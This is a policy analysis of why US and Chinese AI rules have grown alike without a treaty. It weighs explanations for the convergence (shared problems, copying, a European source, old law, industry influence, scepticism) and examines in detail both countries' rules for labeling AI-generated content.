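# Why US and Chinese AI rules have grown alike without a treaty, and whether safety rules could follow

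## How the United States and China make AI rules, and what convergence means

The United States and China have no treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), yet some of their domestic AI rules have grown alike. The clearest example is labeling. Chinese measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require online services to label the content their AI systems generate. On 2 August 2026, the California AI Transparency Act began requiring the companies behind large image, video and audio generators to mark their output too. No agreement between the two countries called for either rule. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office that puts the start a day early, Becker, the act's author, credits work with European officials and never mentions China. The two countries also have similar rules on deepfakes (realistic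 synthetic images, audio or video of a person), on filing or publishing details of an AI system, and on who owns what a machine produces.

The two countries' label laws are less alike in their details. China began requiring some marking in January 2023, when its rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for technology that generates or alters media, came into force. California's act required companies to embed a hidden, machine-readable label in their output and to offer users the option of a visible one, according to *SB 1000* (2026), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies also had to provide a free tool for detecting content made by their own systems. On 30 September 2026, less than two months after the act took effect, California dropped the visible option and kept the hidden label, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California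 Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). China still requires both hidden and visible labels. Whether the two countries' label laws have grown alike therefore depends on which requirements and dates one compares.

### Who makes the rules in the United States

Congress can pass AI laws for the whole country, and a federal statute can displace state law on the same subject (preemption). Congress has passed only narrow AI statutes, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images published without the subject's consent. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jurisdictions' policies as of 15 August 2026 and found no comprehensive federal AI statute in the United States. Congress has not passed one since. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, but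 Congress was stalling, according to the headline of CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Congress elected in the November midterms could produce a federal standard but expects the present patchwork of rules to continue after the elections.

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but cannot legislate. Policy made this way changes quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 directed agencies to work on AI safety, security and civil rights. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025 and called for a new plan to strengthen American leadership and remove barriers to development.

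US agencies mostly apply older powers to AI. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair or deceptive business practices under a 1914 statute, so it can pursue a company for misleading claims about an AI product without an AI law. The Copyright Office registers works and publishes guidance on how much of a work a person must have created for it to qualify for copyright, though courts may disagree. The National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

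American courts make rules as well as apply them. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the federal trial courts in its region, and a Supreme Court ruling binds every court in the country on federal questions, so one lawsuit over an AI-generated picture can settle a point of law for years. Judges can also strike down a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, and laws that compel or restrict speech, such as labeling and deepfake laws, tend to be challenged on that ground.

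Many of the binding US rules come from the states. In December 2025, President Trump warned states against regulating AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, 2026). California has gone furthest. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bills from a single legislative session that cover employers, advertisers, large platforms, healthcare providers, chatbot companies and attorneys.

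### Who makes the rules in China

China's laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee adopts and the president promulgates, rank above the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Those regulations rank above the rules that individual ministries and agencies issue. Nearly all of China's AI-specific rules belong to this lowest national rank. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a state agency that is also an office of the Communist Party, writes most of those that govern online services.

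Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, worked backwards from the finished texts and concluded that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy staff at technology companies did most to shape China's AI rules. Xi Jinping and other Party leaders set broad priorities and provide the final backstop. One example is China's first major AI rules, which cover the algorithms that recommend content to users. The CAC published a draft on its own on 27 August 2021. By 31 December it had a final text, which the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator also signed, and the rules applied from 1 March 2022. The original concern was control over what people read online. Then in 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms endangered food couriers. The public was furious, and within a year the draft included protections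 for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

The CAC measure took about six months to go from draft to taking effect. California's label law moved more slowly. The legislature passed it in 2024 with a start date of 1 January 2026, and the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amending bill also known as AB 853, then delayed the start to August 2026. An agency that can issue and revise its own rules can move faster than a legislature and faces fewer public disputes. A CAC measure and a Californian statute have quite different legal rank and origins, even where they impose the same duties.

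Several other bodies fill in the detail. Standards committees turn general duties into technical instructions. A 2023 standard, for instance, clarified how companies should apply the watermarks that the deep synthesis rules required. Local governments also write rules, and Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted regulations to promote their AI industries in 2022. Chinese courts have a weaker role than American ones. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), the highest court, issues general interpretations that lower courts must apply, and it selects "guiding cases" that they should consult. Ordinary judgments guide other judges but do not formally bind them, so if a Beijing court grants copyright in an AI-generated image, a court in another province may decide differently.

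China has no comprehensive AI statute either, although the government has promised one. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both mention AI legislation, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared. In May the State Council put faster work on a comprehensive law on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November an official of the national planning agency again promised to speed it up, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that the country still had no unified AI law. The Standing Committee session that closed on 6 November adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and a revised Water Law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).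 The session's only vote on AI was to ratify an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The nearest thing to a national AI law is probably Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance and security supervision. It creates no detailed duties for companies, but it gives the CAC's later rules a statutory basis.

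### What convergence means

Convergence means that two countries' rules become more alike over time. In *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991), the political scientist Colin Bennett stressed a point that writers often overlook, which is that similarity today doesn't show convergence, because the countries may have been alike all along. Showing convergence requires comparing the rules on at least two dates and finding that they have become more alike. For example, both countries tied copyright to human creativity long before generative AI existed, so a shared requirement for a human author could be an old similarity.

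Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill's *Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence* (2005) also defines convergence as an increase in similarity over a period. It measures convergence by how far the differences have shrunk, whether the rules have become stricter or looser, and how many countries and policies the change covers. In January 2023, China had a binding rule on labels and the United States did not. California had one by August 2026, so the gap had narrowed through stricter regulation. The September amendment moved California away from China by removing the visible option. It also moved California closer by abolishing the exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users, which the Chinese measures do not have.

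Convergence is uncoordinated when it happens without a treaty or a bilateral agreement. It can still result from one country copying the other, or from both drawing on a third model such as European law.

Bennett also distinguished the aspects of a policy that can converge, including its goals, content, instruments and outcomes. A similar division is useful for AI rules, which can converge at four levels: instrument, wording, purpose and enforcement.

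The instrument is the tool a government picks, such as a label or a filing with an agency. Similarities between instruments are easy to spot and easy to overestimate. For example, rules that require filing a document with a regulator and rules that require publishing one on a website both count as disclosure, but only filing gives an official the document before anyone else sees it.

Rules with similar wording can impose different duties. China's deep synthesis rules call, in English translation, for a "conspicuous label in a reasonable position". The original visible-label clause in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* required a disclosure that was "clear, conspicuous, appropriate for the medium of the content". The shared word "conspicuous" is partly a translator's choice. More importantly, the Chinese provider had to apply the label itself wherever content might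 mislead the public, while the Californian provider only had to offer it to the user.

A rule's purpose is harder to determine from its text, and governments usually have several purposes at once. Both sets of label rules aim to stop people being fooled. The Chinese rules accompany instructions to keep to "the correct political direction", and Sheehan traces the rules to the Party's long-standing concern with online content. By contrast, Becker said of the Californian act, "The goal isn't to tell people what to believe." A politician's account of his own bill warrants some caution, but the texts support the contrast, since California's act contains no test of a message's political content.

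Enforcement covers who checks compliance, what the penalties are and how often they are imposed. Under the Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists investigations, fines on both companies and responsible managers, suspension of business and, at worst, criminal liability. The same rules require some services to file their algorithms with the CAC, which had approved thousands of filings by October 2025. Labeling drove a rise in enforcement during 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). California relies on government lawyers to sue for civil penalties under an act that is only four months old. Evidence on enforcement is thin, and scholars often leave the subject out. Prabhakar and colleagues, for example, score each country's policies as written and do not estimate whether enforcement works.

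### Why California can stand for "US rules"

Most of the American rules that resemble Chinese ones come from states, and the most important come from California. It is still defensible to call them "US rules". There is no general federal AI statute, so companies' binding AI duties come from state law. State laws also reach companies based elsewhere. California's label act covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state, and a company that must build hidden labels into its image generator for Californians has little reason to maintain a second version without them for everyone else.

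But this assumption compares all of China with the most heavily regulated part of the United States, which is bound to exaggerate the similarity. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. Tobey and colleagues point out that no other state has such a ban, so a comparison based on that bill would describe only California. A company may also choose to apply California's standard nationwide, but that choice gives a user in Texas no legal claim if the company later reverses it.

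State AI rules are also vulnerable to federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft that two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, offered in June. A statute of that kind could suspend many of the American rules compared here. The dispute continued into late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the group's campaign against every federal attempt since the previous December to override state AI laws. The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties, so California can pass laws similar to China's but cannot negotiate a treaty with it. That limit matters more for the safety of the most capable models than for labels.

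### Main rules, 2022 to 2026

The dates below are when each rule took effect, unless otherwise noted in the table. The date for SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, comes from the legislative tracker LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025), and the date of the Chinese draft on human-like AI services comes from the legal directory Chambers.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | |
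| 10 January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis | |
| 16 March 2023 | | Copyright Office guidance on works containing AI-generated material |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI services | |
| 19 May 2025 | | TAKE IT DOWN Act (signed) |
| 1 September 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | |
| 29 September 2025 | | California SB 53 (enacted) |
| 27 December 2025 | Measures on human-like AI interaction services (draft) | |
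| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | California SB 243 on companion chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | | California AI Transparency Act |
| 30 September 2026 | | California SB 1000 |

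## Competing explanations for similar rules

China's labelling rules took effect before California's, but California had a companion chatbot law in force on 1 January 2026, when China had only a draft. Neither sequence explains why the two countries chose similar rules. Possible explanations are that both governments faced the same problem, one copied the other, both followed Europe, long-standing institutions in each country reasoned alike, or companies steered both governments. Sceptics say there is little to explain, because the similarity is mostly on paper.

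More than one explanation can apply to a single rule. A scandal may start the drafting, a foreign statute may supply a definition, and lobbyists may narrow the requirements before the rule takes effect. But the explanations lead to different expectations about when rules appear, how closely their wording matches, which institution acts first and how governments enforce them.

### Shared problems

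The simplest explanation is that the same technology causes the same harm in both countries, and each government arrives at the same remedy independently. Celebrity face-swap videos caused an outcry in the United States in late 2017 and in China in February 2019. Lawmakers who saw such videos could want a rule against them without a foreign statute as a model.

The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* (2026) summarizes a study that supports this view. Lin Zhu and three colleagues collected 200 official AI policy documents from 2016 to July 2024. They compared leading regions (California and Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) with less developed ones (Montana and South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). They read the documents for goals and used text analysis to find which terms and actors appeared together. The national strategies differed: Washington funded research and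 issued voluntary guidance, while Beijing set out a plan and steered companies towards it. Local policies were much more alike. California and Guangdong both built ties between universities and technology companies, and Montana and Qinghai both wrote modest, general plans. The researchers conclude that a region's wealth and technical capacity matter more to its AI policy than its political system does.

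The article calls this convergence, though it describes similarity between places rather than policies growing more alike over time. Most of the local policies it covers also aim to attract talent or retrain workers. Few companies object to such policies, so they are a weak guide to duties that cost companies money, such as labeling. In one of the article's examples, American states adapt the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology because it is ready to use, which is not independent discovery.

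A harder objection is that governments can respond to the same problem in different ways. A government worried about deepfakes could ban the software, punish people who publish the videos, let victims sue or require labels. The shared harm explains why both countries acted, but not why both chose labels. Defenders of the shared-problem explanation can answer that governments have few options. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, acknowledges that registers may look alike because officials face similar administrative problems or have a limited vocabulary for describing AI. Two drafters could then produce similar forms without reading each other's work.

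If this view is right, we should expect each country to regulate a harm after it appears there, regardless of what the other country has done. The two countries' rules would share an aim but few details. The first body to act would be the one that receives the complaints, and enforcement would concentrate on the visible harm that prompted the rule.

### Copying

Chinese policymakers read a lot of foreign material. Sheehan found that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first, in August 2018, reported on a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to identify fake videos. Others cited New York University researchers and American think tanks, including the Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works. American scholarship also had an indirect influence, because the Chinese sociologists whose research lay behind the 2020 article on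 food couriers had built on American studies of algorithms.

Copying may also help explain China's algorithm registry, which Sheehan suggests could have drawn on a New York City directory. While the CAC was consulting experts on its recommendation rules, one of them pointed to the city's new directory of the algorithms its agencies use. China's registry also publishes a short description of what each algorithm does, but it covers companies rather than government agencies.

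The evidence for US borrowing from China is mostly advice to borrow. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* (2023) examined China's rules on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms and urged the United States to learn from them selectively. It advised leaving out the political content, such as the duty to "dispel rumors", which it regarded as partly a tool of speech control. It recommended protections that it did not consider inherently authoritarian: conspicuous labels, complaint channels, and a requirement that services prompt users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice. It also argued that a country competing with China in technology should compete on regulation too. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) also said that other countries' regulators could learn from the Chinese rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen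 cited the EU and China as proof that AI regulation is practicable, and argued for imitation on the ground that compatible rules make it easier for companies to enter each other's markets.

However, such advice does not show that lawmakers adopted it. The Asia Society paper reported little appetite in Washington for concrete AI rules, and Senator Becker credits Europeans for California's label act. The case that China copied America is therefore stronger than the case that America copied China, even though China's binding rules mostly came first.

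If one country copied the other, the second text should appear long enough after the first for drafters to have read and adapted it. Copying could also produce a rule before the harm has reached the second country. The clearest evidence would be in the wording. Two drafters working independently may both require a "clear" label, but they are unlikely to choose the same numerical threshold or the same odd list of exceptions. The first people to act should be those who read foreign material, such as academics and agency advisers in China, or legislative staff and advocacy groups in the United States. Copying implies little about enforcement, because a legislature can copy a text without setting up an agency like the one that made the original work.

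### A common European source

Both countries may instead have followed the European Union. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect." *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. The effect is de facto when companies that have built a product to meet EU rules sell the same product elsewhere, and de jure when other governments adopt laws that resemble the EU's.

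For the de facto form to occur, the EU market must be too large for companies to abandon, its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere on at least some points, and its officials must be able to write and enforce them well. Demand must hold up when compliance raises the price or limits the product. It must also cost more to keep two versions than to sell the compliant one everywhere, as can happen when the rule affects a feature that engineers set early in development. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought there was a "modest chance" that companies would show AI labels outside Europe because removing them could look dishonest.

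Governments may follow the European text because they expect it to be good and to suit their goals, or because the EU promotes it in international bodies or through trade rules. Adopting a similar law also costs less once local companies comply with the EU's version.

Siegmann and Anderljung considered a de jure effect more likely in China than in the United States, because China had adopted many EU-inspired laws before. But they doubted that China would include protections for individuals against the state's own use of AI, and they noted that China had already written some AI rules, which left less room for European influence. Companies also often make separate products for the Chinese market already. Siegmann and Anderljung use this to explain why Chinese rules would struggle to spread abroad through products, and it should also make a de facto effect of European rules in China less likely.

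The structure of China's rules also fits the EU model poorly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) points out that the AI Act sorts systems by risk across the whole economy, while China has regulated one use at a time, as the United States tends to do. The paper describes China's approach as a hybrid of the European and American ones. If China took anything from the AI Act, it was more likely a particular duty or definition than its overall design.

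European influence may also have weakened since 2022. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports Anton Leicht's argument that the AI Act has faltered. He says that the EU has repeatedly delayed the act's implementation, that its enforcement against the most advanced developers is politically fragile, and that technology regulation has become too prominent for Europe to set rules for others quietly, as it once did. Delays would weaken the de facto effect most, because companies have little reason to redesign a product for a rule that nobody enforces, while governments can still borrow wording from a delayed law.

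The common source could also be a technical standard. Hadfield and Clark (2026) observe in *Regulatory Markets* that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to technical standard-setting organizations outside government. If Chinese and American drafters relied on the same standard for hidden labels, for example, their technical requirements could match closely even if neither had read the other's statute. Hadfield and Clark add that attempts to set global standards tend to fail once they go beyond very abstract principles.

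If US and Chinese rules are alike because they share a common source, both should come after a third text and resemble it at least as much as they resemble each other. The European Commission or a standards body should move first, followed by companies that already comply. Enforcement would still be national, but it should be easiest where companies have already changed their products for Europe.

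### Why timing cannot separate copying from a common source

If California adopts a rule two years after China adopts a similar one, California may have copied China, or both may have drawn on the same European proposal. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) usually moves faster than California's legislature, so a shared source would often make California look as if it were following China.

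The result also depends on whether one compares first drafts or final texts. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the act came into force in August 2024. China finished its rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis between the proposal and the agreement, so it was ahead of Europe on final texts but behind on first drafts. Drafters can read a proposal as easily as a statute, so the date of the first draft matters for influence.

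Timing can still rule out an explanation. In November 2019 the CAC issued rules on online audiovisual services that required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. According to Sheehan, the requirement was vague and the deep synthesis rules later replaced it with a more detailed one. But the 2019 rules came 17 months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the Act cannot be the source of China's first labeling requirement. Timing also undermines an example in Chun and colleagues' account of the Brussels effect. They cite the right to be forgotten in the Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 as a product of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which dates from 2016. Any European influence on the Philippine act must have come from something earlier.

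Distinguishing the two explanations requires other evidence. If the Chinese and Californian rules share an incidental detail that appears in no European text, a European source cannot account for it. If each shares details with the European text that the other lacks, direct copying becomes less plausible. Drafting records, consultation responses and sponsors' statements also help, though the statements need caution because a Californian senator gains little by crediting Beijing. *A Global Comparison* similarly treats clusters of AI registers in time and place as a sign that policies may have spread, but not as a test of whether learning, competition, coercion or shared norms spread them.

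### Old law and similar reasoning

Judges and officials usually apply existing law first when they face a new technology. If two countries' older laws rest on similar ideas, extending them by analogy can give similar results without either country copying the other. Copyright is the clearest case, since a US or Chinese judge can start by asking what a person contributed to an AI-generated picture. China's legislature also extended existing law in 2019, when it addressed face-swapping by amending the part of its civil code on people's rights in their own likeness.

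China's algorithm registry also grew out of older practice. Sheehan notes that Chinese authorities have long required people to file basic details of construction projects, books and even the color of cars. They later extended the practice to websites, and in 2019 the CAC created a filing system for blockchains, so a registry of algorithms was a small extension. Chun and colleagues write that the Biden administration's executive order, which set more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies, largely built on existing laws and agencies.

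Older laws and regulatory habits can explain differences between the two countries' AI rules as well as similarities. China has long required filings, which gives it a reason to register algorithms that the US lacks, so an American registry would need some other cause. Where the two countries' older laws already agreed, as on copyright, similar AI rules may not be convergence.

This explanation makes the fairly distinctive prediction that courts and agencies will act before legislatures, soon after the first lawsuit or complaint. It also predicts that the wording will echo each country's own older statutes, so that a Chinese AI rule looks more like other Chinese rules than like an American one, and that enforcement will rely on existing penalties and procedures and differ wherever those differ.

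### Companies as co-regulators

*Techno-Federalism* (2025), by the lawyer Jason Jia-Xi Wu in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, gives the fullest argument that industry lies behind the convergence. Wu rejects the picture of a contest between democracy and autocracy because it leaves out companies and local governments. In Wu's account, the two countries are moving towards a middle ground from opposite ends. The United States is giving up decades of free-market technology policy for national security goals, but the Constitution limits federal power, so states and companies do much of the work, with inconsistent results. China is loosening a centralized system to combine national security with local experiment. Both arrive at a fragmented form of governance, which Wu calls "partial convergence".

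Wu attributes the similarity to industry self-governance. Technology companies control access to AI, supply it to governments and profit from it, so regulators at every level depend on them. Companies use this dependence to discipline regulators, often by playing one jurisdiction against another or by appealing to local governments' wish to protect local business. As AI becomes a matter of national security, these companies also take on a geopolitical role, which fragments regulation further.

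Wu calls the resulting arrangement "techno-federalism". Ordinary federalism divides power between a central government and states or provinces, and techno-federalism adds the technology industry as a third holder of regulatory power. Like ordinary federalism, it spreads authority away from the center and encourages local governments to compete with new and often business-friendly policies. Wu identifies three differences. Techno-federalism developed in response to AI rather than being designed in a constitution. It leaves unclear which body is responsible for what, while ordinary federalism aims for clear divisions. Companies' market norms also shape it more than government decisions do.

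The model covers software, hardware and infrastructure. In software, Wu finds that regulators in both countries have given developers and platforms considerable freedom, and that some local governments treat company policies and industry standards as part of the law on liability. In hardware, central governments traditionally had more control, but global supply chains let companies exploit differences between jurisdictions. In the struggle over chips, companies now both enforce national security policy and are targeted by it.

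Wu doesn't claim that the two countries developed in isolation. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, made Chinese officials more worried about the political effects of recommendation algorithms. They responded by tightening censorship, not by strengthening privacy law as Americans might have expected.

Wu's thesis is hard to apply to labels or deepfakes, mainly because the convergence it describes concerns who governs. Two countries could both share power with companies and still write opposite label laws. To explain similar duties, the thesis needs a further claim, perhaps that companies persuade both governments to adopt practices the companies already follow, or that companies supply the terms officials think in. Sheehan gives an example of companies supplying terms. The phrase "deep synthesis" entered Chinese policy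 debate through a 2020 report by the technology company Tencent, which considered "deepfake" too negative.

Company pressure can also keep rules different. *AI regulation*, which models how governments and technology companies interact, starts from the premise that one country's rules may lead other governments to adapt theirs and companies to change their strategies to escape those rules. A company that profits by moving between jurisdictions needs their rules to differ. Wu's mechanism relies partly on such differences, so it fits his "fragmented" outcome better than it fits two matching label laws.

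If companies drive convergence, we should expect rules to appear after leading firms have adopted a practice or published a proposal, and to borrow industry's terms and standards. Local governments would act soon after the companies. Enforcement would be light and uneven, and would rely heavily on companies' own reports.

### Similarity on paper

Sceptics dispute how much convergence there is. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, a RAND paper that Oliver Guest co-wrote, examines the two countries' approaches to general-purpose AI and finds that their domestic regulation differs in focus and key principles. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) analyzes networks of terms in official American, European and Chinese texts, which share a vocabulary of safety, risk, transparency and accountability. It argues that this agreement breaks down once officials turn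 the words into procedures, a pattern it calls "terminological convergence coupled with operational fragmentation".

The sceptics' best evidence concerns whom the rules protect and how. Sheehan concludes that China's rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) goes further, arguing that recent measures, including those on generative AI, offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly serve to inform industry and help coordinate it so that AI can grow. Sceptics can also point to when the state steps in. In practice, Chinese regulators came to treat the filing of generative AI services much like a license, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, while a violation in California normally leads to a lawsuit after the fact.

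These are strong reasons not to treat rules as equivalent because their wording matches. They explain less well why the two countries chose the same instruments, since governments with opposed aims could have chosen different ones. A study of vocabulary is also more relevant to statements of principle than to specific duties. A hidden label in an image file works the same way whatever the legislature hoped to achieve, as long as someone makes companies include it.

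The sceptical view therefore depends mostly on enforcement. It predicts that the texts will match in general terms but differ in definitions, exceptions and penalties. Similar dates would mean little, and different kinds of institution would take the lead in each country. Investigations and penalties should still differ widely after both countries' rules have been in force for some time. If they began to target the same conduct with similar results, the sceptics would lose their strongest argument.

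### What each explanation predicts

Enforcement is hard to compare without fixed categories. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classifies rules by features such as whether they apply to a technology or its uses, whether the state intervenes before or after the fact, and how it enforces them. The taxonomy covers China's generative AI measures and the Biden administration's executive order, which have very different legal force. Classifying rules by when the state intervenes is useful here because a rule that stops a product's release and a rule that punishes a later violation may use nearly the same words.

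Timing is the weakest of the four tests. Wording is the best test for copying or a common source, especially where the texts share details that a drafter had no obvious reason to choose. Enforcement is the main test of the sceptical view.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Who moves first | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared problems | Follows the harm in each country | Same aim, few shared details | The body that receives complaints | Concentrates on the harm that prompted the rule |
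| Copying | Second rule follows publication of the first | Shared incidental details, absent from third texts | Advisers, academics and staff who read foreign law | No clear prediction |
| Common source | Both follow a third text, at different speeds | Each text resembles the third at least as much as the other | The EU or a standards body | National, but easier where companies already comply with the EU rule |
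| Old law and similar reasoning | Follows the first lawsuits or complaints | Echoes each country's older statutes | Courts and agencies | Uses existing powers and penalties |
| Industry | Follows company practice or proposals | Uses industry terms and standards | Companies, then local governments | Light, uneven and reliant on company reports |
| Sceptical view | Similar dates carry little meaning | Matches in principles, differs in definitions and penalties | Different kinds of body in each country | Remains different over time |

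## Labels on AI-generated content

Label rules are a good first test of these explanations because both countries specify them down to the individual fields in a file. If California had based its rules on China's, or if both had based theirs on a European text, some of those details should match.

### China's path from 2019 to 2025

China built up its label rules over six years, starting with a vague 2019 requirement to label false audio and video. The 2022 recommendation rules made platforms responsible for some of the labelling. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, or OCPL, 2026) cites Article 9, which required a platform that found unlabelled synthetic material to label it before distributing it further.

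The deep synthesis rules introduced the combination of hidden and visible labels that China still uses. The CAC's January 2022 draft already required labels (Creemers, 2022, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions*, English translation). The final version covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Article 16 requires a hidden label on everything a service generates, and Article 17 requires a visible one where the content might confuse or mislead the public.

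Neither article specified a size or format for the label. In August 2023 a national standards committee proposed both in a draft guide and accepted comments on it for three days. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the guide called for a notice such as "AI-Generated" in a corner of the screen. The notice had to cover at least 0.3% of the screen or use text at least 20 pixels high.

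The CAC then drafted separate measures on labels alone and took comments until 14 October 2024 (China Daily, 2024). The CAC, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the final text in March 2025. It took effect on 1 September 2025 together with GB 45438-2025, which OCPL describes as China's first mandatory national standard on AI. Officials presented the package as a move from law based on principles to law enforced through technology.

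### Who labels what in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a rough English version of the labeling measures, assigns duties to AI services, platforms, app stores and users, with the heaviest on AI services. They must add a visible label in the situations covered by Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules, and the label must remain when a user downloads, copies or exports the content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of the mandatory standard, lists typical cases, including chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps and text-to-image tools. Each case applies only if the public might be confused, and OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define this condition.

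The standard requires the text on an image to sit at an edge or corner, with a height of at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. An image of 1080 by 1920 pixels therefore needs characters at least 54 pixels high, well over twice the minimum in the 2023 draft guide. The text must combine a term for AI with a word for "generated" or "synthesized". A video must show the same kind of notice in its opening frames for at least two seconds at normal speed. Audio needs either a spoken notice at an ordinary pace or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

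The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content, and is compulsory even where no one could be misled. The standard prescribes a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content) and which holds a short string of values. These record whether the content is definitely (1), possibly (2) or suspected to be (3) AI-generated, the name or code of the company that produced it, and the platform that distributed it. They also include the company's unique number for the item and the platform's own number for it. Two reserved slots can hold security information, such as a digital signature. Watermarks embedded in the picture or sound itself are optional.

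Platforms must check what users upload, and their duty depends on what they find:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a prominent notice that it is.
- If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the notice tells viewers that it may be.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected AI output.

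In each case the platform also writes its own name and number into the file. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labeling materials. Users must declare AI-made content when they publish it, and the measures forbid maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels, or supplying tools to do so.

The main exception, in Article 9 of the measures, allows a service to give users a copy without the visible label if they ask for one and its user agreement sets out their responsibility for labeling. The service must then keep a log for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file.

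The measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the relevant agencies to handle under existing laws. A service must also submit its labeling materials when it files its algorithm or undergoes a security assessment, so officials can examine the labels without waiting for a violation.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed its act as SB 942 in 2024. AB 853 amended it in 2025, postponing its start and adding duties for platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 rewrote much of it on 30 September 2026.

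The act began to apply on 2 August 2026 and covered companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users and were publicly accessible in the state. Under the California Legislature's text, companies had to include a hidden label in images, video and audio giving the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Users could choose whether to add a visible label. Each company's free detection tool had to let anyone upload a file or submit a link to check whether that company's system had made or altered the content. A person who doesn't know which generator made a picture may therefore have to try several companies' tools.

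The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a company that omits its hidden labels for 30 days could owe $150,000 at one violation per day. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, but members of the public cannot (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

SB 1000 dropped the user threshold and the visible option. In an argument reproduced in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Senator Becker said visible labels imply that labeled content is suspect and unlabeled content is real, and neither inference is safe. The committee's staff also described how someone can discredit a genuine photograph by running it through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for an AI watermark. TechNet, an industry group, called visible labels unfeasible. The California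 Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to losing them because they are the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from.

The objection is serious because few people will upload a picture to a verification tool before they share it. Becker's point about unlabeled content applies equally to China, where visible labels are compulsory but often missing, as the enforcement record shows.

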